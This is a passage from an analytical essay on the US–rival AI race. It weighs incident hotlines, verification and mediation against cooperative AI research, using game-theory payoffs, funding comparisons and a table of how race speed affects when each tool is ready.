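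Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, so verification could be enough to stop it. They only work out what follows if supporters of racing are right about superintelligence, so their argument does not show that the risk of war is high. If those supporters are wrong, both the risk of war and the benefit of winning the race are smaller.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. Vaynman and Volpe think military and civilian AI are too alike to justify that optimism. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the chance that states adopt verification may be higher than 10 percent. At 30 percent, verification would cut the risk by 0.24 percentage points.

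Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff from a joint race to 1, because a race makes several disasters more likely, including nuclear war and loss of control over AI. A race would also leave governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate.

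This change does not remove the dilemma. Whatever its rival does, a country still gets more by racing (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). The case for restraint therefore rests on their further claim that each country's choice influences the other's. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back if the country does, and *r* the chance that it holds back if the country races. The expected payoff is 3*q* for restraint and 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*, for racing, so restraint is better if *q* exceeds *r* by more than one third. If the rival would always race against a country that races (*r* = 0), the country should hold back if it sees a greater than one in three chance that the rival will do the same. With the original payoff of 2 for a joint race, that chance would have to be greater than two in three.

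Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything about the payoffs except their order, so the one-third threshold is only an illustration. It still gives a reason to measure how far one government's restraint changes the other's behavior. If a decision to race doubled the baseline risk from 4 to 8 percent, it would add 50 times as much risk as the hotline in the example removes. A tool that made governments somewhat more willing to hold back could therefore reduce risk by much more than its direct effect alone.

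### How much money does each approach have?

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit funder. EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* describes the money as an endowment for grants, scholarships, workshops and similar work. Over ten years, that would be $1.5 million a year. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the funder gave about $30 million in 2025, but its causes also include AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

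The Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call of June 2026 is large by this standard. Its $10 million would fund 10 of the largest grants, at $1 million each, or about 33 of the smaller ones, at $300,000 each. However, none of the call's priorities is about relations between states.

Governments spend far more on diplomacy and inspections. The US State Department's diplomatic operations cost billions of dollars a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, so it spends the equivalent of the $10 million call in little more than a week.

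These totals are a poor guide to what an extra dollar would achieve. Most diplomatic spending has nothing to do with AI, and the incident hotline depends more on willing leaders than on money. A research field with a budget of a few million dollars a year could grow quickly with a few million more, although the extra research would prevent wars only if governments used it. This difference in how much money helps is the main reason the hotline has a lower chance than verification in the $10 million example.

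The comparison also depends on who is spending. A philanthropist can pay for a prototype inspection device or an unofficial meeting of experts, but only a government can appoint an ambassador or order officials to answer a hotline. A foreign ministry may find it harder to spare a few weeks of a senior official's attention than $10 million.

### What if one state pulls ahead within months?

The chance that an approach is adopted in time depends on how long the race lasts. The Moscow hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis began, but the inspections for the INF Treaty took years to negotiate. If the chance that somebody wins the race is *h* each year, the chance that an approach needing *t* years is ready first is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If a new research tool took three years to reach governments and a treaty with new verification technology took six, their chances would be (1 − *h*)^3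 and (1 − *h*)^6.

| Tool | Time needed | Ready in time if *h* = 30% | Ready in time if *h* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hotline | 10 months | 74% | 37% |
| New research tool | 3 years | 34% | 3% |
| Treaty with new technology | 6 years | 12% | Under 0.1% |

The hotline is about six times as likely as the treaty to be ready in the slower race, and about 500 times as likely in the faster one. Research and treaties both arrive too late in a short race, so the advantage goes to whatever already exists, and statecraft in general has no advantage over cooperative AI.

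In the earlier example, suppose the chance of adoption falls from 0.2 to 0.05 for mediation and from 0.1 to 0.01 for verification, but only from 0.8 to 0.7 for the hotline, because the governments have already announced one. With the original 4 percent baseline, the hotline now cuts the risk by 0.07 percentage points, verification by 0.008 and mediation by 0.005.

A sudden lead would also make preventive war more likely. If the risk from fear rose from 2 to 10 percent, the total risk would be 12 percent. Verification would cut that total by 0.04 percentage points and the hotline by 0.07. The hotline would still rank highest, even though it does little about the main danger, and the three tools together would remove only about one hundredth of the total risk.

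An agreement that relied only on inspection visits and switching off chips might do better. If two frightened governments had a 5 percent chance of reaching one in time, and it removed a fifth of the risk from fear, it would cut the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. Officials could improve the chance of reaching an agreement by drafting the terms and training inspectors before any country pulled ahead.

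The speed of the race also affects the baseline. Delaney suggests that a rival would probably notice an AI breakthrough that unfolded over months or years. A much faster breakthrough might not leave the rival time to attack, and a much slower one might never give the leader a decisive advantage. A lead that opens within months may therefore be especially dangerous.

Sarah Kreps, in a collection she contributed to with Brundage and Fearon, sees the greater danger in a long period when nobody knows what rivals' AI can do, and argues that a faster, more open race could be safer. This is possible even if the faster race is riskier each year. For example, a 0.4 percent annual risk of war adds up to about 4 percent over ten years, which is more than a 3 percent risk in a single year. But Brundage expects speed to cause accidents, and a hurried government has more reason to hide its progress than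 to share it.

It may also be hard for any state to pull ahead so quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring a decisive advantage, and note that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. A state that can steal the leader's model has less reason to start a war, which gives both countries more time to finish tools that take longer to develop. If companies made their models much harder to steal, a large lead would become more likely.
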